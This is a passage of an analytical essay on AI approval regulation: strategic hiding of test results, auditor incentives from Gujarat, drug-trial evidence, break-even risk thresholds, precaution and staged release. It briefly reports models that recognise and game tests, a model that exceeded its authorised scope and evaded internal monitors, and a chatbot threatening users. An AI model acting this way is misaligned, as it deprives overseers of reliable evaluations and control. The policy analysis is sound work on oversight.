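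Suppose a regulator refuses any system that is less than one-third likely to be safe, allows full release above two-thirds, and grants limited access in between. If a public test puts the probability of safety at one-half, the system gets limited access. The developer could privately run a second test that shows for certain whether the system is safe, and reveal the result only if it is. It would then get full release for a safe system and hope to keep limited access for an unsafe one.

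The regulator can foresee this. If it thinks the developer is more likely than not to have run the second test, it responds to silence by lowering its estimate of the probability of safety to below one-third, and it refuses. It therefore also refuses a developer that stopped after one test, because it can't tell that developer from one that hid a second result. This problem disappears if the regulator knows how many extra tests the developer can run, because the developer can then show the results of all of them. Developers therefore have their own reason to want a trustworthy record of their testing.

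Researchers have begun to build models of this kind for AI. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) sees considerable scope for game theory here, but warns that a model that omits something important could mislead people who take it at face value. The paper suggests using game theory to examine evaluation-based arguments in safety cases. This seems wise because the results above depend so much on what the regulator can see.

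In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), the AI system itself has the hidden information, and the human user has to decide how to respond to the signals it sends. This could also matter for approval, because a developer may pass on misleading results in good faith if the model can recognise a test.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a whole market, with a regulator that can require safety reports, commission audits before release or fine a company. In one version, the regulator follows fixed rules and must wait eight months between audits and ten between fines. In another, a language model makes the regulator's decisions. Simulations like this can help compare policies, but they cannot establish how much real developers hide, because the modellers choose the waiting times and the companies' behaviour.

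### Evidence from pollution and medicine

The best experiment on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules limited auditors to three consecutive years with the same plant, and the regulator could ban anyone who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

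Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a package of changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
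- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the limit. For dust and soot in the air, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

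The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from replacing bad auditors with better ones. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

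The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because higher pay does little if a plant can bribe an unchecked auditor, and checks do less if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to get hired. Some false reporting continued under the new system.

A regulator should be careful about applying the result to AI. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, whereas two honest evaluators of an AI model could disagree because they scored cheating differently, as METR's results for Sol show. The Gujarat regulator had also cut off the electricity or water of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study, so a truthful report could hurt a plant. A truthful evaluation of an AI model may change little if nobody has the power to act on it.

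Medicine offers less direct evidence, but far more of it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

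Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95 percent interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent studies were favourable, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would be. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The evidence on harms was too limited to show whether sponsorship affected those results.

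Part of this difference may be innocent, because a company has little reason to pay for a large trial unless it expects the drug to work. But companies can also compare their drug with a weak treatment or choose doses that favor it. Differences on the usual quality checks did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did better than others on one of those checks, blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment. Cochrane also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their results. A regulator who reads a developer's safety report should therefore look at the results before the summary, and ask why the company chose its tests.

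Mixed funding may reduce the problem without removing it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 percent of the trials funded by industry alone, compared with 80 percent of those that also had other funders.

Having academic authors on a trial offers little protection either. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials in *The Lancet*. Academic authors entered the data without the involvement of the sponsor or a contract research company in only one of them. Outside evaluators of AI may likewise depend on the developer for the records they analyse.

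### How AI developers have behaved

Nobody has comparable numbers for AI, so the evidence consists of individual cases. In one, Anthropic set its own threshold for pausing development, promising to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

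The change is reasonable in one respect, because the public may be no safer if Anthropic stops and a less careful company takes its customers. But a promise to pause matters most when keeping it is expensive, as it is when a strong competitor could take those customers. A regulator that had relied on the old policy would have lost its main protection when it was most likely to need it. This is a good reason to put thresholds in law or in the conditions of approval, where the developer cannot change them alone.

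OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers always put revenue first. The company made the decision after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Developers also publish some results that embarrass them, as OpenAI did when it reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors.

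However, developers already have commercial reasons to avoid sudden, traceable harm, such as the harm a model would cause by attacking third parties while working for a customer, so the case is weaker evidence about slower harms. OpenAI also chose the tests and decided what counted as a bad result. Outsiders know that it held this model back, but not how many models developers released after similar results.

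### Which remedies would help

A register of tests would deal most directly with hidden results. The developer would tell the regulator in advance which tests it planned to run, how it would score them and when it would stop. It would then have to report every result. Because engineers run safety tests constantly while they build a model, the register would have to separate these from the tests that support an application for release. The regulator could also inspect computer logs to see whether the developer ran the same test many times before submitting a result.

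Registration would not stop a developer from choosing a weak test. In the example with 100 systems, the regulator approves 15 unsafe ones even though the developer reports everything. For the most serious dangers, the regulator therefore needs to choose or at least approve the tests, and to keep some secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

Independent evaluators could run those tests under rules like the ones in Gujarat. Developers would pay into a common fund, the regulator would assign evaluators at random, and a second team would repeat a random sample of their work. The regulator would have to set the scoring rules beforehand, so that a disagreement between the two teams points to a mistake or a false report. Random assignment would be difficult at first because few organisations can test frontier models. Until more can, the regulator could at least choose the evaluator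 and pay it from the fund.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company for months. They could see abandoned tests and discussions about what to report, and they might notice a problem before anyone writes it down. But they may also come to see things as their colleagues do. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But in Duflo and colleagues' own study, auditors reported more truthfully when their incentives changed. Someone other than the developer should pay embedded evaluators, and they need the right to report directly to the regulator.

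Employees may know about a hidden result even when no evaluator does. If 20 people know, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. Protection from dismissal and lawsuits and a secure way to contact the regulator would both raise that chance. These measures would do little about a danger the company never tested for, because there would be no result to report.

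Penalties matter because concealment can be profitable. The developer in the earlier example would lose $300 million by waiting three months. If it could avoid that delay by hiding a bad result, with a 10 percent chance of being caught, a fine would have to exceed $3 billion to make concealment unprofitable on average. If better monitoring raised the chance to 50 percent, a fine just above $600 million would be enough. Companies in other industries, including Boeing and the robotaxi company Cruise, have withheld information from their regulators.

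If the law heavily penalizes developers for hiding bad results but does not require testing, their safest course can be to avoid tests that might produce such results, since they cannot hide what they never learned. A duty to disclose therefore has to come with a duty to run a minimum set of tests and a rule that an untested danger counts against the developer.

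## How should a wrong approval be weighed against a wrong refusal?

Better tests and honest reporting give a regulator a more accurate estimate of how dangerous a system is, but to decide whether to approve it, the regulator also has to compare the harm a wrong approval would do with the harm a wrong refusal would do. Most people would accept a 1 percent chance of serious harm from a drug that cures a fatal cancer, but not from a hay fever tablet.

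### The break-even probability

Suppose that a system brings a benefit B if it is safe and does net harm H if it is unsafe, and that the probability of its being unsafe is p. The regulator measures both against what would happen after a refusal, so refusing counts as zero. On average, approval is worth

(1 − p)B − pH

Approval is the better choice when this is positive, which means

p < B / (B + H)

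If B is $5 billion and H is $495 billion, the threshold is 5/500, or 1 percent. At p = 0.5 percent, approval brings an average gain of $2.5 billion. At 2 percent, it brings an average loss of $5 billion. (The same formula gives the 80 percent bar in the earlier example of a developer that designs its own test, where H was four times B.)

Now suppose H is ten times larger, at $4,950 billion. The threshold falls to about 0.1 percent, and approving the system with p = 0.5 percent now loses about $20 billion on average. Even if further testing halved p to 0.25 percent, the regulator should still refuse. The estimate of H can therefore matter more than the tests. Tests of a model also reveal little about H, because the damage from a cyberattack depends on things like how many hospitals run the vulnerable software and how quickly they can restore it. A regulator may learn more about H from hospital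 managers and emergency planners than from another month of testing.

B and H include only what the release would change. If a rival already sells a similar model, refusing this one prevents less harm and deprives the public of less benefit. Some companies reason this way when they judge a model by its marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the risk it adds beyond that from existing models and other technologies. This is reasonable for a single decision but can mislead over many. If each of ten releases adds 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major attack, every developer can truthfully call its own addition small, even though the ten releases together add 3 points.

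The formula also treats a dollar of harm to a bystander as equal to a dollar of benefit to a customer. Someone who thinks companies need a stronger justification for endangering people who never agreed to the risk can give harm to bystanders extra weight, which raises H and lowers the threshold.

### The calculation for drugs

Medicine has data on both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. Drug trials usually limit the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5 percent, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated which limit would do the least harm for each disease.

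They assume that a drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects. The harm of refusing a working drug depends on the severity of the disease, which they score from 0 to 1 using US data on deaths and disability. They set the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 on the same scale, which is the average harm from medical treatment. They also count harm during the trial, when patients may be taking a useless drug or, if the drug works, everyone else is waiting for it. They then choose the trial size and pass mark that minimise the total expected harm.

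An earlier version with the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), gives results for 25 diseases, on the assumption that half of all candidate drugs work. Five of them show the pattern:

| Disease | Severity | Best limit on the chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
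| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

In the published version, the best limit is 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5 percent is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. The best trials for the most severe diseases are smaller, because enrolling each extra patient delays a drug that others urgently need.

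The gap follows from the break-even formula. The benefit of a working pancreatic cancer drug is about 0.71 per patient and the harm of a useless one is 0.07, so approval is the better choice unless the chance that the drug is useless exceeds about 91 percent. For prostate cancer, the threshold is about 42 percent.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also work backwards from the usual standard to find how harmful each mistake would have to be to justify it. A trial with a 2.5 percent limit and a 90 percent chance of detecting a working drug would be the best choice for a rare disease with a severity of about 0.02, which is milder than any of the 25 diseases. Even if a regulator never states how it weighs the two mistakes, outsiders can work out the weights from its decisions.

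The results depend heavily on what the regulator believes before the trial. If it believes that 60 percent of candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer work, instead of 50 percent, the best limit on the error rate nearly doubles, from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. The prior beliefs of AI developers and their critics differ by much more than ten percentage points.

An AI regulator can copy the reasoning but not the numbers, because most of the harm from a bad drug falls on patients who chose to take it, whereas an AI system can harm people who never used it. The calculation also relies on death and disability records, which have no equivalent for frontier models. Even in medicine, official practice has changed slowly. The FDA has published guidance on drug trials whose main conclusions come from Bayesian methods, which combine earlier evidence with new results. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical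 trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the first approach the guidance proposes is still to calibrate the trial to a set rate of wrong approvals.

### When experts disagree about the danger

Experts who read the same test results for an AI system may estimate p very differently. Suppose B is again 5 and H is 495, and one expert puts p at 0.2 percent and another at 3 percent. Approval brings an average gain of 4 if the first expert is right and an average loss of 10 if the second is.

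The regulator could average the two estimates. The mean is 1.6 percent, above the 1 percent threshold, so the regulator would refuse. This makes sense if each expert is equally likely to be right. But some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which is closer to the lower estimate. Here it is about 0.8 percent, so the regulator would approve.

Under a worst-case rule, the regulator acts on the most pessimistic estimate, 3 percent, and refuses. It does not have to decide which expert is more likely to be right, but it ignores the gain of 4 that it may be giving up.

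Minimax regret takes that gain into account. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice the regulator could have made. If the regulator approves and the pessimist is right, its regret is 10. If it refuses and the optimist is right, its regret is 4. Under this rule the regulator picks the option with the smaller maximum regret, so it refuses. This rule also needs no judgement about who is more likely to be right.

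Other sets of estimates separate the rules:

| Estimates of p | Ordinary average | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One expert at 0.2%, one at 3% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| One expert at 0.2%, one at 1.4% | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Four experts at 0.2%, one at 3% | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |

With two experts, minimax regret and the ordinary average always lead to the same decision in this example. They differ once several experts agree, because only the highest and lowest estimates affect the maximum regret. Ignoring how many experts agree is a weakness if the four optimists reached their views independently, but much less of one if all four relied on the same developer's report.

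The worst-case rule paralyses the regulator when nobody limits whose estimates count. Asking another expert can raise the highest estimate but never lower it, so a safe model may become harder to approve as the regulator consults more people. A rival could block a model by finding one pessimist with good credentials. If the regulator looks at the worst possible outcome instead of the worst estimate, it would never approve anything, because approval could always end in a loss of 495, however unlikely. The rule is more reasonable when refusal does little harm and the regulator counts only estimates that experts can defend with evidence.

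### The precautionary principle

Under the weak version of environmental law's precautionary principle, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone affordable protection against serious or irreversible harm. The 1992 UN Rio Declaration contains a version of this. This weak version is hard to object to, but it does not establish when a regulator should refuse a product.

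The strong version of the precautionary principle holds that an activity that might cause serious harm should not go ahead until its supporters have shown it is safe. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, written by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, leans this way because it places the burden of proof on those who want to carry out the activity.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance because refusal carries risks too. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, for example. A regulator that must avoid every possible serious harm can neither approve nor refuse. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to work only because people notice some risks and overlook others. AI has the same problem, since refusing a model that finds software flaws may leave hospitals open to attack.

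Defenders of precaution can answer that the risks on the two sides may differ in kind. Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued in 2014 for reserving the precautionary principle for threats of ruin, meaning harm that spreads widely and leaves no chance of recovery. An average is a poor guide to such harm, because a society that is ruined once cannot make up the loss later. If each new system had a 1 percent chance of causing ruin, the chance of ruin by the hundredth release would be 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100). A regulator that used the formula would have to count in H all the later benefits that ruin would destroy, making H enormous and the threshold tiny.

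A regulator can delay a decision or approve a refused system later, but it cannot recall an open-weight model after release. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence before an irreversible release. But refusal can also cause irreversible harm, because a patient may die while waiting for a better treatment.

If H is large enough, the argument from ruin would justify refusal over a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster, and someone can imagine such a chance for almost any technology. Regulators therefore need a test of which catastrophes are credible. They could require, for example, a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen and evidence that the system can perform the difficult steps. The argument also gives little help when refusal might lead to catastrophe too, for instance if the blocked model could have helped stop a pandemic. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions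 against catastrophe, provided that governments consider the downsides of those precautions.

### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

Many cases end without an agreed value for p. Suppose the threshold is 1 percent and, after testing, the evidence is compatible with any value from 0.2 to 3 percent. Neither side can prove its case, so the regulator refuses approval if the developer bears the burden of proof, and the system goes on sale if the government bears it.

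The burden of proof should depend on which mistake is worse. When a wrong approval does 99 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, as it does with B = 5 and H = 495, it makes sense for the developer to lose if the evidence is unclear. For a minor update to a model that people have used safely for a year, the two harms are much closer, and the government could be required to justify a refusal.

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence exists. A developer that will be refused approval if the evidence is inconclusive has a reason to run better tests and give evaluators more access. It can also usually test its own system more cheaply than anyone else can.

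A safe system must be able to meet the standard of proof. If the regulator demands three billion trials without a failure, or proof that nobody will ever misuse the model, the burden of proof amounts to a ban. Splitting the burden between developer and regulator would avoid this. The developer would have to address a published list of serious dangers with tests of an agreed quality. If the regulator then still wanted to refuse, it would have to name a specific danger and give evidence for it. This would work badly for dangers that nobody has thought to list, so the regulator would need some power to add to the list.

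### How much proof a new rule needs

A similar dispute concerns the laws themselves. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, saying that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, took a more moderate position. It argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies, and it called for more research on risks, a registry, evaluations and incident reports.

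Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that too high a standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, fixed its Bing chatbot after it began threatening users in 2023, but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what they can easily measure. Even a clean record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986, and by the calculation used earlier for clean trials, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 percent.

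Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting. But the dangers of tobacco and fossil fuels turned out to be real, and a fair test would also include technologies whose feared harms never came. Casper and colleagues add that five of the article's 17 authors had ties to companies that the article did not list. Readers should know about these ties, but they do not make the article's argument wrong.

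The most useful contribution from Casper and colleagues is a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Their list of 15 goals includes registration of frontier models, risk assessments by independent evaluators, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

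The break-even formula supports much of this. An unnecessary process rule creates some paperwork, so a small probability of danger can justify it. A wrongly imposed ban does far more harm, so a ban needs stronger evidence. The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors wrote something similar about highly committal policies, and supporters of evidence-based policy have also asked governments to help produce evidence, for example by giving independent researchers who test models protection from lawsuits.

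The remaining disagreement is about what to do in the meantime. Process rules improve the evidence for later decisions, but a regulator that must decide on a model this week may still have too little. This is the evidence dilemma again, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not recommend a policy for it.

Waiting may not bring better evidence. The same survey finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. A regulator that waits for conclusive results could find the next model harder to assess than the current one.

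Several developers faced a version of this dilemma in 2025, when they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards. The later trial with 153 volunteers found no clear benefit to novices from that year's models. This finding does not make the safeguards a mistake, because a regulator should judge a precaution by what people knew when they took it, and the drawbacks of the safeguards were probably small compared with the harm from a biological attack. Refusing to release the models would have needed a stronger case.

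### Numerical limits on risk

Some industries state in advance how much risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give two examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries, companies operating between two such limits must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

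An AI regulator could set similar limits. For example, it could prohibit any release that raises the yearly chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people by more than 0.01 percentage points. Some AI laws already define a catastrophe by its size, such as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but these definitions don't include an acceptable probability.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in setting a limit on risk in advance. It makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the estimate, that the risk is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, lets the regulator treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently. Developers also remain free to find cheaper ways of staying below the limit. The regulator can still protect some groups more than others, as US rules for oil and gas facilities do by setting stricter limits near schools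 and hospitals.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate the probabilities. In *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this criticism. AI has caused few large accidents to learn from, and the information needed is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have intelligence on possible attackers.

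Breaking the problem into steps helps only partly. Suppose that a biological attack has five steps, and an expert estimates that an attacker with the model has a 30 percent chance of completing each step after completing the earlier ones. The chance of completing all five is about 0.24 percent. If the true figure for each step is 40 percent, the total is about 1 percent, roughly four times as high. A developer that wants approval could therefore lower each estimate slightly and end up well below the limit, without any one estimate looking dishonest. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about different steps, so that none of them can steer the total. This makes deliberate understatement harder, but the experts may still make the same mistakes.

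A regulator that declines to estimate p still has to decide. If it approves a system with B = 5 and H = 495, it acts as though p were below 1 percent. Stating that assumption lets others challenge it. The regulator can also calculate the break-even value, here 1 percent, and ask whether the evidence puts p clearly above or below it. A rough estimate of 0.001 to 0.01 percent is enough to approve this system, and one of 5 to 50 percent is enough to refuse it. When the range includes 1 percent, a more precise figure will not help without better evidence, and the decision has to rest on who bears the burden of proof.

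Koessler and colleagues propose a similar compromise. They would use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of skill that trigger extra safeguards or a pause, because testers can measure skills more reliably than they can estimate the chance of an attack. For example, a regulator might work out how well a model would have to guide a novice through laboratory work before the risk became unacceptable, and then test for that level of skill. Risk estimates would inform decisions but not determine them until estimation methods improve.

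Someone still has to choose the limits, and that choice depends on values as much as science. For drugs, Montazerhodjat and Lo propose a board of patients, doctors, companies and others that would advise the FDA on how harmful each kind of mistake is and leave the decisions to its officials. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set the limits for AI. For now, developers mostly set their own, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no established way to check their decisions before a release.

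## When should a regulator wait, and when should it learn from limited use?

The break-even formula assumes that the regulator decides once. But a regulator can often delay the decision, or allow a small release and decide about the rest later. Either can be better than approving or refusing immediately, depending on where the missing information will come from.

### The value of keeping a choice open

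The idea comes from disputes about land. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a wilderness that someone wants to develop before anyone knows how much people will value it later. Development is permanent, but preserved land can still be developed later, so anyone who expects to learn more has an extra reason to wait. Claude Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, published the same year, applied similar reasoning to a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their average will take irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk. Economists call the value of what a decision-maker could learn by waiting quasi-option value, or option value for short. The OECD points out that it exists only if there is a chance to learn more.

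Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an AI system is unsafe, and the regulator is planning for two periods. A safe system brings a benefit of 10 in each period. An unsafe one brings no benefit and does harm of 100 in its first period of full use, after which everyone can see the damage and the regulator withdraws it. Releasing the system to everyone now is worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

If the regulator instead waits one period, and tests then reveal the truth, it releases only a safe system. That is worth

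0.9 × 10 = 9

By waiting, the regulator gives up an average benefit of 9 and avoids an average harm of 10.

Without the tests, waiting would be worth nothing, because the regulator would reach the second period with the same 10 percent chance that the system is unsafe and only one period of benefit left, and would have to refuse release. The option value is therefore the full 9. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) warn in *Quasi-Option Value* against confusing this figure with the net advantage of waiting, which here is only 1. Option value is never negative, but immediate release can still be the better choice. If the chance that the system is unsafe were 5 percent, releasing it now would be worth 14 and waiting would be worth 9.5.

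The two choices are equally good at about 9.1 percent, which is the break-even formula with one period's benefit, 10 / (10 + 100). A regulator that ignored the option to learn would compare release with permanent refusal and approve anything below 16.7 percent, or 20 / (20 + 100). It would then release too early between 9.1 and 16.7 percent, and above that range it would reject systems that a test might have cleared.

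The value of waiting depends on how good the tests are. If they catch only a fraction s of unsafe systems, waiting is worth 9 − 10(1 − s), which beats immediate release only if s is above 90 percent. With tests that catch 80 percent, waiting is worth 7, less than immediate release. Fisher and Hanemann note that information usually has to be produced by a research programme. A three-month delay therefore has no option value if nobody has planned a test.

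### Learning from a tenth of the users

Now suppose that tests cannot settle the question and only real use can. The regulator could release the system to a tenth of users in the first period and to everyone in the second if it turns out to be safe. If the harm grows with the number of users, this is worth

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.9

If a single user can cause the whole harm, it is worth

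0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = −0.1

| Choice in the first period | Harm grows with the number of users | One user can cause the whole harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release to everyone | 8 | 8 |
| Release to a tenth, and use reveals the truth | 8.9 | −0.1 |
| Wait, and tests reveal the truth | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, a small release is worse than either approval or refusal, because the public takes the whole risk and gets only a tenth of the benefit. Bad advice about medicines belongs in the left-hand column, since limiting the release to a tenth of patients limits the harm to roughly a tenth. A model that could guide someone through making a dangerous virus belongs in the right-hand column, because one person in the first group of users is enough to cause the full harm.

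For harms of that kind, who the users are matters more than how many there are. Vetting that cut the danger during the first stage by nine-tenths would seem to make the limited release worth 8.9 again, but it would also keep criminals out, so a first stage without incidents would be little evidence of what they would do later. To learn that, the regulator would have to pay people to attack the model, and it would then still be relying on tests.

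The figure of 8.9 also assumes that release to a tenth of the users would reveal everything. When only development can produce the information, Fisher and Hanemann regard the practical question as how much development the decision-maker needs. Off the coast of California, a few exploratory wells could show whether there was enough oil to sell. A small release can likewise reveal common faults, but not rare ones. By the 3/n rule, after a million uses without a failure, there could still be up to 3,000 failures in the next billion. In the two-period example, the limited release beats full release only if it exposes more than 91 percent of unsafe systems.

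Some harms will not appear in a small group however long it uses the system. For example, a shared model can cause many hospitals to fail at once only after they all depend on it. Other harms, such as the loss of a skill, may take years to appear. Staged release therefore suits systems whose likely harms, such as wrong answers to customers or faulty computer code, are frequent, small in each case, quick to appear and easy to trace.

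### Why economic models disagree about speed

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the best-known economic case for going slowly. In their model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the technology has become. Society learns just by watching, as each year without a disaster lowers its estimate of the risk, and the pace of learning does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology.

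In their worked example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and if one is going to happen, it arrives after 20 years on average. When it does, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The estimated chance of a disaster falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one, and to about 3 percent after 40 years. The least dangerous sectors should adopt first, and the rest should follow at an increasing pace. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

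A more capable technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. It would do more damage in a disaster, and the fast growth it brings puts most of the gains far in the future, so a short delay gives up little of the total. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, a more capable technology should spread faster.

Companies in this model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, for instance if social media platforms profit from AI disinformation that harms democracy. A tax set separately for each sector would correct both problems. If the government cannot set such taxes, it can keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allow it in the others. The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, though. The 20 percent, for example, is twice the median answer in a survey of AI experts on existential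 risk.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. In his two-period model, the regulator discovers harm only through use, and its chance of noticing equals the share of the market that has adopted the system. Let b be the benefit per period, d the damage if the system is harmful, μ the chance that it is, and δ the weight on the second period. If the regulator can later stop the use, full release is worthwhile when

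b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

With b = 1, d = 10 and almost equal weight on both periods, this holds until μ reaches about 18 percent. A regulator that could not learn would stop at 10 percent. Between those two values, finding out whether the second period will be safe is worth an expected loss in the first.

Gans also finds that, when use is reversible, it is best to release to everyone or to nobody. Under his assumption, a small release reveals little. In the earlier example, releasing to a tenth of users would then have only a 10 percent chance of exposing an unsafe system, and the value of the limited release would drop from 8.9 to −0.1.

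In his model, small releases become attractive when adoption is permanent. With the same numbers and a μ of 8 percent, a regulator that would otherwise release to everyone should start with about 64 percent of the market. At 11 percent, a regulator that would otherwise refuse should start with about 45 percent. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best first-period release for an optimist, which would approve on what it already knows, and a pessimist, which would refuse.

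| Where the regulator learns | If use can be stopped | If use is permanent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From real use | Larger release | Smaller for an optimist, larger for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory | No change | Smaller for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* similarly finds that, for genetically modified organisms, the case for waiting can disappear if only an irreversible step yields information. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments over a pause. His model supports that advice best where use is hard to reverse, or where a small trial yields a disproportionate amount of information for its share of the market.

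*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models learning both before and after release. Before release, the company pays for tests. After release, the information is free, but the public bears the harm if the product is bad. An ideal regulator would set three thresholds for its confidence that the product is good. Before release, it would abandon the product if confidence fell to the lowest threshold and approve it if confidence rose to the highest. After release, it would withdraw the product if confidence fell to the middle threshold. A product can rightly stay on sale at a level of confidence too low for a new approval, because its use is still producing benefits and information.

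The company in the model earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad. Without regulation, it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it. The government can make the company pay for harm, order withdrawals, or control both approval and withdrawal. The threat of withdrawal alone makes the company do some testing before release, however expensive the tests are, because a product that enters the market close to the level at which the government would order withdrawal will soon be withdrawn and earn nothing.

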